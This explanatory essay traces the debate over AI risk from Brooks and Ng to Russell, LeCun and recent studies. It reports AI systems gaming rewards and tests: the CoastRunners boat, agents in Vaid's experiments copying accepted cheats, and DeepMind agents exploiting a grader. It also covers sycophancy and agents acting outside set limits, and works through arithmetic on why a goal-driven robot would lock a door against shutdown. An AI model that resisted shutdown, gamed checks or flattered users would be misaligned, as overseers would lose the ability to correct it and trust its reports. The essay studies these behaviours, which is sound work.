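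This calculation doesn't use the most likely arrival date, so moving that date from 2060 to 2300 changes nothing as long as the chance of an early arrival stays at 10%. To justify ignoring the problem, a sceptic had to argue that this chance was tiny, that the machine would be harmless or that the research would be useless. Ng's later figure of 1 in 10 million for the whole risk would justify ignoring it, because the same research would then save an expected 80 lives at $5 million each, and the money would do far more good elsewhere.

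Governments and insurers routinely plan for events with much less than a 10% chance of happening. People can abuse arguments about unlikely disasters by inventing one so large that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh everything else, but 10% is not a minute chance.

Waiting to start until the machines were visibly close, as a sceptic could also have proposed, would work only if people got enough warning. Training a new researcher takes about five years. Kokotajlo's group, which follows the subject full time, brought its forecasts forward by a year or more in less than three months. If a society waits for well-informed people to agree that the danger is near, it may have too little time left to train new researchers.

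The twenty years that began with Brooks's essay end in 2034. Lifland's group and Legg expect human-level AI or something close to it before then, while Erdil and Ng think it will probably take longer.

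## Does danger require intention or malice?

Brooks's timeline of a "few hundred years" was for "malevolent" AI, and Ng's of "hundreds or even thousands" was for AI that turns "evil" or becomes sentient. If a machine could be dangerous without being malevolent, evil or sentient, both men could be right about their timelines and still be wrong to reassure people.

### Four things that come apart

The two men conflated at least four properties a machine could have: consciousness, which means having experiences; malice, which means wanting to hurt people; goals of its own that nobody gave it; and great skill at pursuing a goal it was given.

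A mouse presumably has experiences, but nobody would call it malicious. A cat waiting at the door has a goal of its own and means no harm. A guided missile has no feelings or malice and did not choose its target, but it is dangerous because it is good at reaching that target.

Brooks distinguished having a will from having ill will. In the essay that Robohub republished, he wrote that machines with a will were far off "whether they be deeply benevolent or malevolent". But he also called the missing ingredient "sentient volitional intelligence", which ties will to consciousness, and he told people to relax about machines that are deliberately evil. Ng separated intelligence from sentience, then reassured people by saying that sentience was nowhere in sight.

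Bostrom's argument requires only a far more capable version of what the missile has. Somebody gives a machine a slightly wrong goal, and the machine plans well enough to achieve it at everyone else's expense. Whether the argument also requires the machine to have goals of its own depends on what that phrase means. The warnings allowed that a machine could adopt an aim because it helps with the goal people gave it, or that training could leave it with an aim its makers never intended. They did not require a machine to invent a purpose from nothing, which is what Etzioni was ruling out when he talked about calculators.

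Part of Brooks's list of conditions still holds, because a machine can't get around people without understanding a good deal about them. But that condition requires competence, and a machine could meet it without any malice.

### Russell and Hawking on competence

In *The Myth Of AI*, a talk that Edge published four days after Brooks's essay, the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier (2014) asked readers to imagine cheap 3-D-printed drones that fly around killing people. Teenagers, terrorists or a computer program might be sending them, or the whole thing might be random. Lanier thought this made little difference, because the drones do the killing. He wanted society to control the drones and stop worrying about whatever mind might be behind them.

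Lanier was right that the victims would not care whether the harm came from a random process or a competent planner, but the people defending them would. Unlike a random process, a competent planner would look for another printer after the police seized the first, whether or not it hated anybody.

Both Brooks and Russell joined the discussion that followed. In his comment, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, Russell agreed that some arguments for alarm were bad, including crude uses of Moore's law and the idea that consciousness and evil intent might suddenly emerge. He complained that many contributors were answering those arguments and ignoring better ones from Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Russell was worried about "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", meaning the ability to choose the actions whose expected results score best on some measure, which a human designer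 has presumably specified.

Russell saw two problems. A system's objective may not match what people value, which is very hard to pin down, and any sufficiently capable system will take up instrumental goals such as surviving and acquiring more resources. He also observed, as a mathematical point, that if an objective leaves out some of the things a system can affect, the system will often push those things to extremes.

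A small example shows why. Suppose a program divides 100 units of water between a power station and a river full of fish. People value both, with diminishing returns, so their real measure adds the square roots of the two amounts. An equal split is best:

√50 + √50 ≈ 14.1

The designer forgets the fish and writes down only the electricity. The program now sends all the water to the power station, since every unit left in the river would lower its score. On the real measure, the result is:

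√100 + √0 = 10

The program drains the river without any malice toward the fish. Russell also pointed out that such harm doesn't require an evil genius working in secret. Making machines better at achieving whatever objective they have is the ordinary purpose of AI research, and by 2014 companies were spending billions a year on it.

Hawking made the same reply more memorably in October 2015, answering questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the answers. A teacher of AI wrote that he had what he called "The Terminator Conversation" with every class. He told students that software has no motives and merely optimises a function people wrote, so the real danger was unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases. He asked whether his view and Hawking's could be reconciled.

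Hawking thought machines could be dangerous without malice, and blamed the media for the impression that he feared evil ones. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who doesn't hate ants but drowns them by flooding their anthill. A biologist objected that living things compete because evolution selected them for it, and a machine would have no such history. Hawking accepted that a designed machine could have any goals at all. But he cited Omohundro's argument, which Russell had also made, that it would probably try to survive and acquire resources in order to achieve them.

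This reply shows that a machine can be dangerous without malice or consciousness. It leaves open how wrong a machine's goal is likely to be, and how soon any machine will be competent enough for a wrong goal to matter. A dam builder can drown ants because people are so much more capable than ants, and Brooks could still say that no machine would be that much more capable than people for centuries.

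### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell's usual example is a robot sent for coffee. It can't fetch the coffee "if it's dead", he told Vanity Fair, so it has a reason to stay switched on even if nobody programs it to value its own existence.

Put some numbers on it. Delivering the coffee is worth 1 and failing to deliver it is worth 0. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way. The robot can prevent this, perhaps by locking a door, but the detour costs 0.02. Its expected scores are:

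Do nothing: 0.9 × 1 = 0.90

Prevent it: 1 − 0.02 = 0.98

A program that picks the option with the higher number will lock the door, even though its calculation includes no fear, pride or wish to live. In general, such a robot will interfere whenever doing so loses less value than the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the task.

In 2019 Russell gave a starker version, in which a robot can press a button that disables the human. He said the robot would press it however small the chance of a shutdown, but that holds only because pressing it carries no penalty. In the example above, a 1% chance would not be enough, because doing nothing would score 0.99. By this arithmetic, a robot would take precautions against likely interruptions when the penalty was small. It would fight off every remote threat only if its task were more valuable or its method carried a smaller penalty.

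The robot must also represent the off switch, foresee that someone may use it and have some way of stopping them. A Roomba does none of this, so it doesn't resist being switched off. The example shows that a machine can resist shutdown without a survival instinct if it can recognize that shutdown would keep it from completing its task.

### Would anybody build such a robot?

The best answer to Russell is that a machine's goals have to come from somewhere, and engineers would have to be very careless to supply dangerous ones. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave an early version, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016). He thought that people who fear a takeover project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, when goals are extraneous to intelligence. This is almost exactly Bostrom's premise that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Pinker concluded from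 it that machines need not seek power, while Bostrom concluded that they may not share our goals.

Other contributors to Edge in 2015 were similarly divided. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who traced the human desire for power to primate evolution and expected machines to have, at least at first, the motives of the organisations that used them. The computer designer Danny Hillis expected machines to be hungry for power. He argued that governments and corporations, semi-autonomous things that people had built to serve them, had already developed goals of their own. The roboticist Joshua Bongard thought the danger would depend on how much leeway people gave machines in meeting the goals they set. He expected a machine that pulled broken widgets off a conveyor belt to be very useful, though it would probably destroy more jobs than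 it created. A machine told to survive, reproduce and improve would, he thought, teach people the most about the different ways of thinking, but they would probably have very little time to learn from it.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed the case from evolution in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They argued that intelligence helps achieve goals but doesn't set them, and that it no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Humans associate intelligence with dominance, they said, because our ancestors were violent primates for whom cleverness brought status. Yet orangutans are highly intelligent and live mostly alone, and female elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies. Since machines never went through natural selection, they argued, machines never needed a survival instinct. *The Selfish Machine* points out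 an odd consequence of this kind of optimism. People might have to fear an evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy but not one they had made themselves.

The essay's argument works well as an answer to the films. But it did not address the possibility that a machine without a survival instinct, like the coffee robot, might still try to survive as a means to some other end. A newer difficulty is that language models learn from enormous amounts of text by people, who did evolve, and pick up some human habits from it, such as conforming to a group, so natural selection may have shaped the models indirectly.

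### LeCun against Russell

When LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, a commenter raised the point it had left out, and Russell joined in with the example of the coffee robot. The Next Web (2019) reported the argument on 10 October. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

LeCun insisted he understood the argument. He thought it was relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them moronic objectives with no safeguards. He gave five replies.

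First, if the robot has only one errand, survival no longer helps it complete its task once the coffee arrives, but companies want machines that keep working. Suppose the robot's task is to fetch a coffee every working day for a year, 250 in all, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off for good before it starts. Doing nothing is now worth 225, and preventing the switch-off is worth 249.98.

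LeCun also said that only a fool would leave out terms that penalise bad behaviour, and that designers would still be able to add more. In the one-coffee example, a penalty of 0.1 for locking the door lowers that option's score to 0.88, so the robot leaves the door open. But it might then hide the switch, which loses 0.03 and scores 0.97. Over a year of coffees, the same penalty would hardly affect the total score. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute said more generally that there are too many caveats to write into an objective. LeCun compared the worry to imagining cars without brakes, which is a fair comparison for dangers that designers foresee.

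LeCun's other two replies were about what people could do if the safeguards failed. He argued that even a superintelligent machine could be physically attacked, just as a virus can kill a person, and that a specialised machine built to neutralise a rogue one would win if it had similar computing power. Physical attack would be less effective against software running in many places at once. The guardian machine would also need a correct objective, so people would first have to solve the problem of giving machines correct objectives. Bengio thought Russell was worried that such guardians would leave people worse off, because they would carry weapons and could go wrong too. LeCun answered that they would be like police with jurisdiction only over machines.

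Zador disputed the arithmetic, arguing that harming people would rarely be the best way to get coffee because they retaliate. He was right to include that risk. If attacking the human carried a 20% chance of losing the coffee, the robot would do better to risk being switched off. But the risk from retaliation falls as a machine becomes more capable, and it applies more to violence than to quieter methods. Zador's own example of a harmless alternative was a force field around the off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. He had made a similar point in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Russell, 2016), where he objected that people who say "switch them off" assume a superintelligent machine would be too stupid to think of that.

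The exchange turned from imaginary robots to Facebook, where LeCun worked. He said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He saw this as ordinary maintenance: engineers notice a bad side effect and change the objective. Russell responded that Facebook's system was not very smart but reached billions of people for hours a day, and that capable engineers had still given it the wrong objective. I would not call either reading wrong, since the company made the mistake and later corrected it.

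 Changing the objective was possible because the system had no means of stopping the engineers.

LeCun thought he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed objective, and that people must therefore be able to update it. He placed their disagreement in the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine whose objective nobody could modify. He considered machines easier to correct than people, because engineers can change their objectives directly. But a person who comes to reprogram the coffee robot for tea threatens the coffee as much as a person who comes to switch it off. A 10% chance of either reduces the robot's chance of getting the coffee by the same amount. Designers therefore can't assume that a machine that plans around obstacles will be easy to modify, and have to ensure that it is.

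LeCun also argued that goals adopted as a means to other goals are much weaker than built-in ones. Money is a counterexample, since nobody evolved a desire for it, yet people will do almost anything to get it. He said existential threats have to be "explicitly designed as such", and Russell replied that nobody had designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger the climate.

Bengio, who moderated, suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not. The figure was Bengio's, but it helps explain their disagreement, because a 0.1% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8 million. TurnTrout, in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, thought LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points but warned that the discussion was confused enough to disorient a newcomer.

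### LeCun in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta to found a company, AMI Labs, and has become more dismissive. Forlini (2026) reported his view on 1 October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. By then, AI agents had acted outside the limits people had set in several incidents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents in one incident often recognised they were doing so and mostly carried on. LeCun blamed leaky test environments, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. However, a leak that let an agent out doesn't explain why the agent was looking for a way out.

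In Seoul on 12 October, Yann LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports him arguing that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. He said developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, and that building AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place. He also argued that no all-powerful machine will suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually in many fields.

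Most of these claims are about competence and speed. They may be correct, but they differ from the 2019 defence that a machine would have no reason to seek power, however intelligent it became. LeCun's remark about fine-tuning is the one that experiments on existing systems can test.

### A boat that went in circles

The classic case of misdirected competence dates from 2016, when OpenAI was training a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. According to OpenAI's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the researchers had assumed the score would reflect that aim.

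The program learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets again and again, instead of racing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* reports that it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) explains that designers often add small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn, and that these can change which behaviour is best. Designers can avoid this by tying the extra rewards to a measure of position. If the boat gains a point for every metre it moves towards the finish and loses one for every metre it moves away, a full circle earns nothing overall.

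Both sides can use this example. The fix is simple, as LeCun would expect, and the failure was harmless. But specialists missed the problem in a simple game and found it by watching the boat. The boat had no malice and, as far as anyone can tell, no experiences. It also had no off switch to protect, so the case supports Russell's point about badly chosen objectives but gives no evidence for or against his point about survival.

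### Agents that cheat on tests

Today's agents understand plain-language instructions, so their makers can tell them not to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how well that works in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could check its code against a file of tests. One test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or tailoring code to them, and required the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that deliberately returned the wrong answer.

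Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a single sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents who received the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it.

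An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Honest warnings in the team chat worked better than rejection, especially before the system had accepted anything.

Vaid favors the explanation that agents read acceptance as permission. When one added line told them that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code they saw was identical. Agents may also simply have learned a working method from the record, which would explain why so many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

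These results are a problem for the claim that only a fool would leave out the safeguards. Vaid put the safeguard in every agent's instructions, and one more sentence or one bad example was often enough to defeat it. But Claude Opus 5.5's results support LeCun. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, so developers can evidently train a model that follows such a rule. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All the tasks were programming puzzles with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

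Google DeepMind saw similar behavior without planting anything. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a run in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. They had solved 37 correctly when one agent found a flaw in the grading program. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes they had "solved" the other 34. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that 9% ignored the instruction not to cheat, 5% hesitated and then joined in, and 24% refused and raised the alarm. Because some agents cheated while others reported the cheating, it is hard to attribute a single intention to the group.

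### Do these systems have goals?

Brooks thought the Roomba had more volition than nearly every other robot of 2014, because it kept cleaning when somebody moved the furniture. Today's agents have much more volition by that standard, since they can try different methods until one works. But he also said that deep learning gave machines no overarching goals or "wants", and that claim is harder to judge.

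LeCun gave a reason for doubt in 2019. He said that engineers train a system in advance to do well on an objective, and that it then carries out the task without regard to that objective. On this view, the boat had learned only a habitual movement. Moving the targets would test this. If the boat went after them in their new places, rather than circling through empty water as before, it could reasonably be said to be pursuing them.

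Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* holds that properly designed systems have conditional goals that are under outside control. Vaid's agents fit this description only in part. Their behaviour depended heavily on what seemed acceptable at the time. They did not simply follow instructions, since they broke the rule, and a fixed desire to pass tests does not explain why one sentence about acceptance raised cheating from 6% to 44%.

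The cheating didn't last very well either. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. This is decent evidence in Brooks's favour that these agents lack overarching goals, at least of this kind.

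Training could give a model a more lasting aim. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, follow up a 2025 finding by Anthropic that models which learn to reward-hack on coding tasks also start to misbehave on unrelated ones. But *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes models that seemed to have learned to seek apparent success, mostly on tasks like those they had trained on. No developer would choose to give a model that aim, but it is very different from wanting to rule the world.

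The coffee robot suggests a sharper test. Suppose that if somebody switches the robot off, a replacement takes over and delivers the coffee 99% of the time. Doing nothing is now worth:

0.9 + (0.1 × 0.99) = 0.999

Preventing the shutdown is still worth 0.98. A robot that cares only about the coffee will now leave the door open and let itself be switched off. If it locks the door anyway, it is protecting something other than the coffee, and it would be a machine with intentions in Brooks's sense. An experimenter could run the same comparison on software agents by changing their instructions, tasks and what would happen after a shutdown. An aim that persisted through all these changes, even when it harmed the assigned work, would be the agent's own goal.

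A machine that understood the test might pass it on purpose, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, so researchers would also want to examine its internal activity. Vaid measured how closely the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, resembled the pattern produced by a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale where working alone is 0 and explicit permission is 1, the model scored 0.49 when it saw a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label, but the margins of error overlap.

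Either kind of robot can do harm, but they need different fixes. A robot whose only goal is to get coffee becomes safe to switch off as soon as there is a replacement. If a robot protects itself for some other reason, a replacement doesn't make it safe to switch off, and its makers would have to find out why it protects itself before they could fix it.

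## Could safety research begun in 2015 be of use?

In 2015 the sceptics doubted that anyone could usefully work on fixes for a machine that nobody had designed. Brooks called the worry "an immense waste of time". Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and said he did not know how to work on it productively. This is a doubt about tractability, or whether working on a problem now would make progress on it. Ng's objection could hold even if the danger were real and fairly close. It is also the easiest of the sceptics' claims to check, because some people started work anyway.

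### Locking up the punch cards

In May 2015 Scott Alexander made a five-step case for taking AI risk seriously. He was more than 95% confident that people would eventually build human-level AI, that machines would go far beyond that level, and that humanity's survival would then depend on their goals. He was only about 50% confident that research could already improve the odds and that people should therefore begin it at once. Most readers who disagreed with him disputed these last two steps.

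A good objection raised in the discussion was that advice written in 2015 on controlling a superintelligence might come to look quaint. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box where German spies couldn't read them.

Some security research from 1945 is still valid. In September of that year, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, finished a secret report proving that nobody can break a cipher whose key is random, never reused, and as long as the message. The proof holds however fast the attacker's computer is. But this early theory left most of later engineers' problems unsolved, including how to stop people from stealing passwords.

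Alexander replied that some problems affect many possible designs, so people can study them without knowing which design will succeed. He gave three examples. A machine that learns from rewards may seize control of the reward, much as people with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains keep pressing the button that stimulates them. A machine that multiplies probabilities by payoffs might obey anyone who threatened it with a large enough disaster, however unlikely. And a machine that takes orders literally might kill everyone if told to bring about world peace.

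The first example was a good forecast, since both the boat that circled for points and the DeepMind agents that exploited a flawed grading program scored without doing the task. The second example has played no obvious part in the failures of today's systems. The third was half right. Language models interpret what people mean much better than Alexander's literal-minded machine, but Vaid's agents still cheated after being plainly instructed not to. People had therefore identified a real problem through armchair thinking before most of the systems that have it existed, but they had not found a solution.

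Alexander also argued against leaving the work to later researchers who would know more, citing Bostrom's treacherous turn and the chance of a fast intelligence explosion. These are reasons early research would be valuable if it succeeded, but they don't make it more likely to succeed.

### What Musk's money paid for

In the week when Schwarzenegger asked Zuckerberg whether the machines would win, the Future of Life Institute announced that the first part of Musk's $10 million would go to 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* put the grants at about $7 million, for projects lasting up to three years. Its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had added $1,186,000 to Musk's money.

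Few of the projects were about superintelligence. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a policy research centre led by Bostrom. Three teams worked on machines that learn what people want by watching them. Dietterich, who had wanted computer scientists to put nearer dangers first, received money for systems that detect when a situation is unfamiliar and ask a person for help. Other grants funded work on making AI systems explain their decisions, keeping weapons under human control, and the economic effects of AI. AI Impacts, which later ran the large surveys of researchers, also received a grant.

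When Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after a year and a half, the recipients had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. The reviewers thought four projects particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others promising enough that they might have funded them directly. Eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and those people would probably have done something similar anyway. The reviewers had also become more worried that some academics were describing their existing work as safety research to get the money.

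Open Philanthropy had helped fund the programme it was reviewing, and the institute's staff read the review before publication, so the doubts in it deserve more weight than the praise. The number of papers is also a poor measure of whether anyone had learned to make AI safer. Judging that requires looking at particular lines of work.

### The rocket equation and the limits of proof

MIRI, which had criticised Brooks's essay, used its grant for mathematics. Its proposal recalled Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 derived the equation for a rocket's motion under ideal conditions, 54 years before anyone put a satellite into orbit:

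Gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

A rocket needs to gain roughly 9 kilometres per second to reach orbit. If its exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, the rocket equation implies that it must start at e³, or about 20, times its final mass. Anyone who did this calculation in 1903 could learn that the rocket would have to be almost entirely fuel, and that dropping empty tanks on the way up would help. So people can sometimes do useful work on a machine before they know how to build it.

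Tsiolkovsky, though, could start from Newton's laws of motion. Nobody had laws like that for intelligent machines, so MIRI had to guess which idealised machine to study. It mostly chose one that reasons by formal proof.

One of its problems was how such a machine could safely improve itself. Before building a successor, the machine should prove that the successor will take only safe actions. The successor will also rely on proofs, so the first machine has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. But the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent proof system strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe, so the machine can't fully trust even an exact copy of itself.

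Another problem was how to design a machine that lets its programmers correct it, a property researchers call corrigibility. In a 2015 paper, MIRI examined several ways of adding a shutdown button and found that none had all the properties it wanted. The following year MIRI published a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Mathematicians found the method interesting, but it needs far too much computing power to be practical.

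IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory funded by the grant programme, argued in its proposal that proofs about ideal machines rest on unrealistic assumptions, "thus not proving much at all". Its rival approach would test machines as they gained experience.

Later events mostly supported the critics. The AI systems that came to matter were neural networks, which don't choose their actions by formal proof and have no written goal for mathematicians to examine. MIRI itself came to see its early agenda as inadequate. In December 2020 it announced that another research programme, begun in 2017, had largely failed too. In January 2024 it said it would prioritise policy and public communication over technical research, because it thought researchers were extremely unlikely to solve alignment in time.

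The best evidence for Ng's view is that MIRI, the organisation that had worked longest on controlling superintelligence, tried to solve the problem in advance and, in its own judgement, did not come close to succeeding. But MIRI drew the opposite conclusion from Ng about what to do, and now wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. If nobody can make progress on controlling a dangerous machine, people can either accept the danger or not build the machine. Ng's objection is therefore reassuring only if the machine is very far away, as he believed.

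### Cleaning robots and off switches

In June 2016 a different group, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which started from machines that already existed. The *Timeline of AI safety* calls it a landmark. The paper uses an office-cleaning robot to describe five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. It might cover a mess instead of cleaning it up, if its reward depends on seeing no mess. It might have to learn what to throw away from an owner who has no time to answer many questions. It might experiment with a wet mop near an electrical socket, or apply office habits in a factory where they are dangerous.

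The paper solved none of these problems, but it turned a vague worry into questions that a machine-learning student could run experiments on. Ng had complained that he couldn't see any such questions. Musk's gift also helped fund the paper, since the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who co-wrote it, did his share of the work on a 2015 grant from that gift.

Also in 2016, Russell and three Berkeley colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, published *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell's coffee robot protects its off switch because it is certain that coffee is all that matters. The paper examines a robot that tries to benefit its owner but is unsure what the owner wants. This robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the owner decide.

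Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. If the owner knows which is true and will switch the robot off when the plan is bad, its expected scores are:

Act at once: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2

Switch itself off: 0

Let the owner decide: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

The robot does best by letting its owner decide whether to switch it off, even though it has no instinct for obedience. The owner knows something the robot doesn't, so the robot would learn from being switched off that its plan was bad. If the owner always chooses well, asking is never worse than acting without asking.

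Real owners make mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly in a fraction p of cases, asking is worth 6 − 10p, which falls below 2 once p is above 40%. In this example, the robot should defer only as long as the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that was 99% sure of its plan would ignore any owner who erred more than 1% of the time. A superintelligence might be very sure of its plans and have good reason to think little of human judgement, so the result is weakest for the machine that worried Russell most. Companies have not built their chat models on this design. The result did show that researchers could learn something definite about off switches without knowing how the machine would be built.

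### Learning from comparisons

The most influential result came from a method for teaching a machine a goal that nobody can write down. In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, described how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had done this with simulated robots and Atari games. Nobody can easily write a formula for a good backflip, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and say which is better. The method works in a loop:

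1. A program controls the robot or plays the game, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or decline to compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to score each moment so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
4. The program learns by trial and error to earn the highest predicted score it can. Its new behaviour provides new clips, and the person compares those.

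The reward predictor turns scores into a prediction with a formula close to the one behind chess ratings. If the two clips have total scores A and B, then:

Chance that the person prefers the first clip = eᴬ ÷ (eᴬ + eᴮ)

If a reward predictor gives two clips scores of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. If the person picks the second, training raises its score and lowers the first's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps a single mistake from having too much influence. They usually trained three predictors and asked people about the clips on which the three disagreed most.

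With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary training on eight simulated robot tasks, even though only ordinary training had access to the true score. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were more mixed. The program did better than ordinary training at a racing game, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. It never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each experiment with human judges took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. One of the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

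The failures were also informative. In one test, the researchers replaced the human judge with software that preferred whichever clip earned more points in the game. When they collected all its comparisons at the start of training, a program playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The predictor had learned only part of the goal, and the program pushed that part to an extreme, as Russell had warned. OpenAI also described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead moved between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to the person watching to have grasped the ball.

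### From backflips to chatbots

OpenAI began applying the method to text in 2019. A language model trained only to predict text does not reliably answer questions, because on the internet one question often follows another. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in March 2022, about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a reward predictor on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to adjust the model so that its answers scored well with the predictor.

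People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That November OpenAI used much the same method to turn a newer model into ChatGPT, and other companies adopted it for their own chatbots. Christiano and Jan Leike, who had both worked on the backflips, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

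Preference learning succeeded in making ordinary chatbots much better behaved. But it trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered users absurdly, after the company had given more weight to their thumbs-up ratings. This weakness matters more as machines improve, because a subtle error in a long proof or a large program is much harder to notice than flattery. A system preparing Bostrom's treacherous turn would also give answers that earned high ratings. Preference learning therefore doesn't provide a way to check a machine that people can't judge.

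### Would companies have done it anyway?

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that companies needed obedient chatbots and would have invented the method for commercial reasons. There is good evidence for this. Christiano and colleagues list more than a dozen earlier studies of machines that learn from human ratings or choices, going back to 2009, and say that two took the same basic approach. Their contribution was to make it work with deep networks on much harder tasks.

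One of the older works they cite is by Ng himself. In 2000 he and Russell published *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, about inferring what somebody is trying to achieve from what they do. Ng later used related methods to teach a model helicopter aerobatics from a human pilot's flights. Russell had come to see this line of work as a way to keep powerful machines on the right goal. Ng knew the work at least as well, but said he could think of no productive way to begin. Unlike Russell, who was thinking of a machine with the wrong goal, Ng was thinking of one that turns evil, and a method for inferring goals doesn't look like a remedy for that.

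The timing also counts against Ng's argument. The researchers used the same seven Atari games that DeepMind had used in 2013, and they did not need the kind of breakthrough he was waiting for. Somebody could have begun similar experiments in the month Ng first made his Mars comparison. The researchers' learning algorithms dated from 2015 and 2016, so the work would have been harder without them, but not impossible.

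The people who did this work had motives beyond selling chatbots. The paper's first page cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as one source of concern about machines whose goals differ from ours. Shane Legg, a co-author, had worried about the danger for years. Half the team worked at OpenAI, which was founded partly because Musk feared what Google might build.

Companies would probably have developed something like preference learning by the early 2020s, once they had language models worth selling. If so, the early start gave researchers a few years of experience with the method and its faults, which was useful, but much less so than inventing something the world would otherwise have lacked. For those who were worried about superintelligence, the method also had a drawback, because it made language models pleasant to use and so helped to start the commercial race that now leaves less time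 for safety research.

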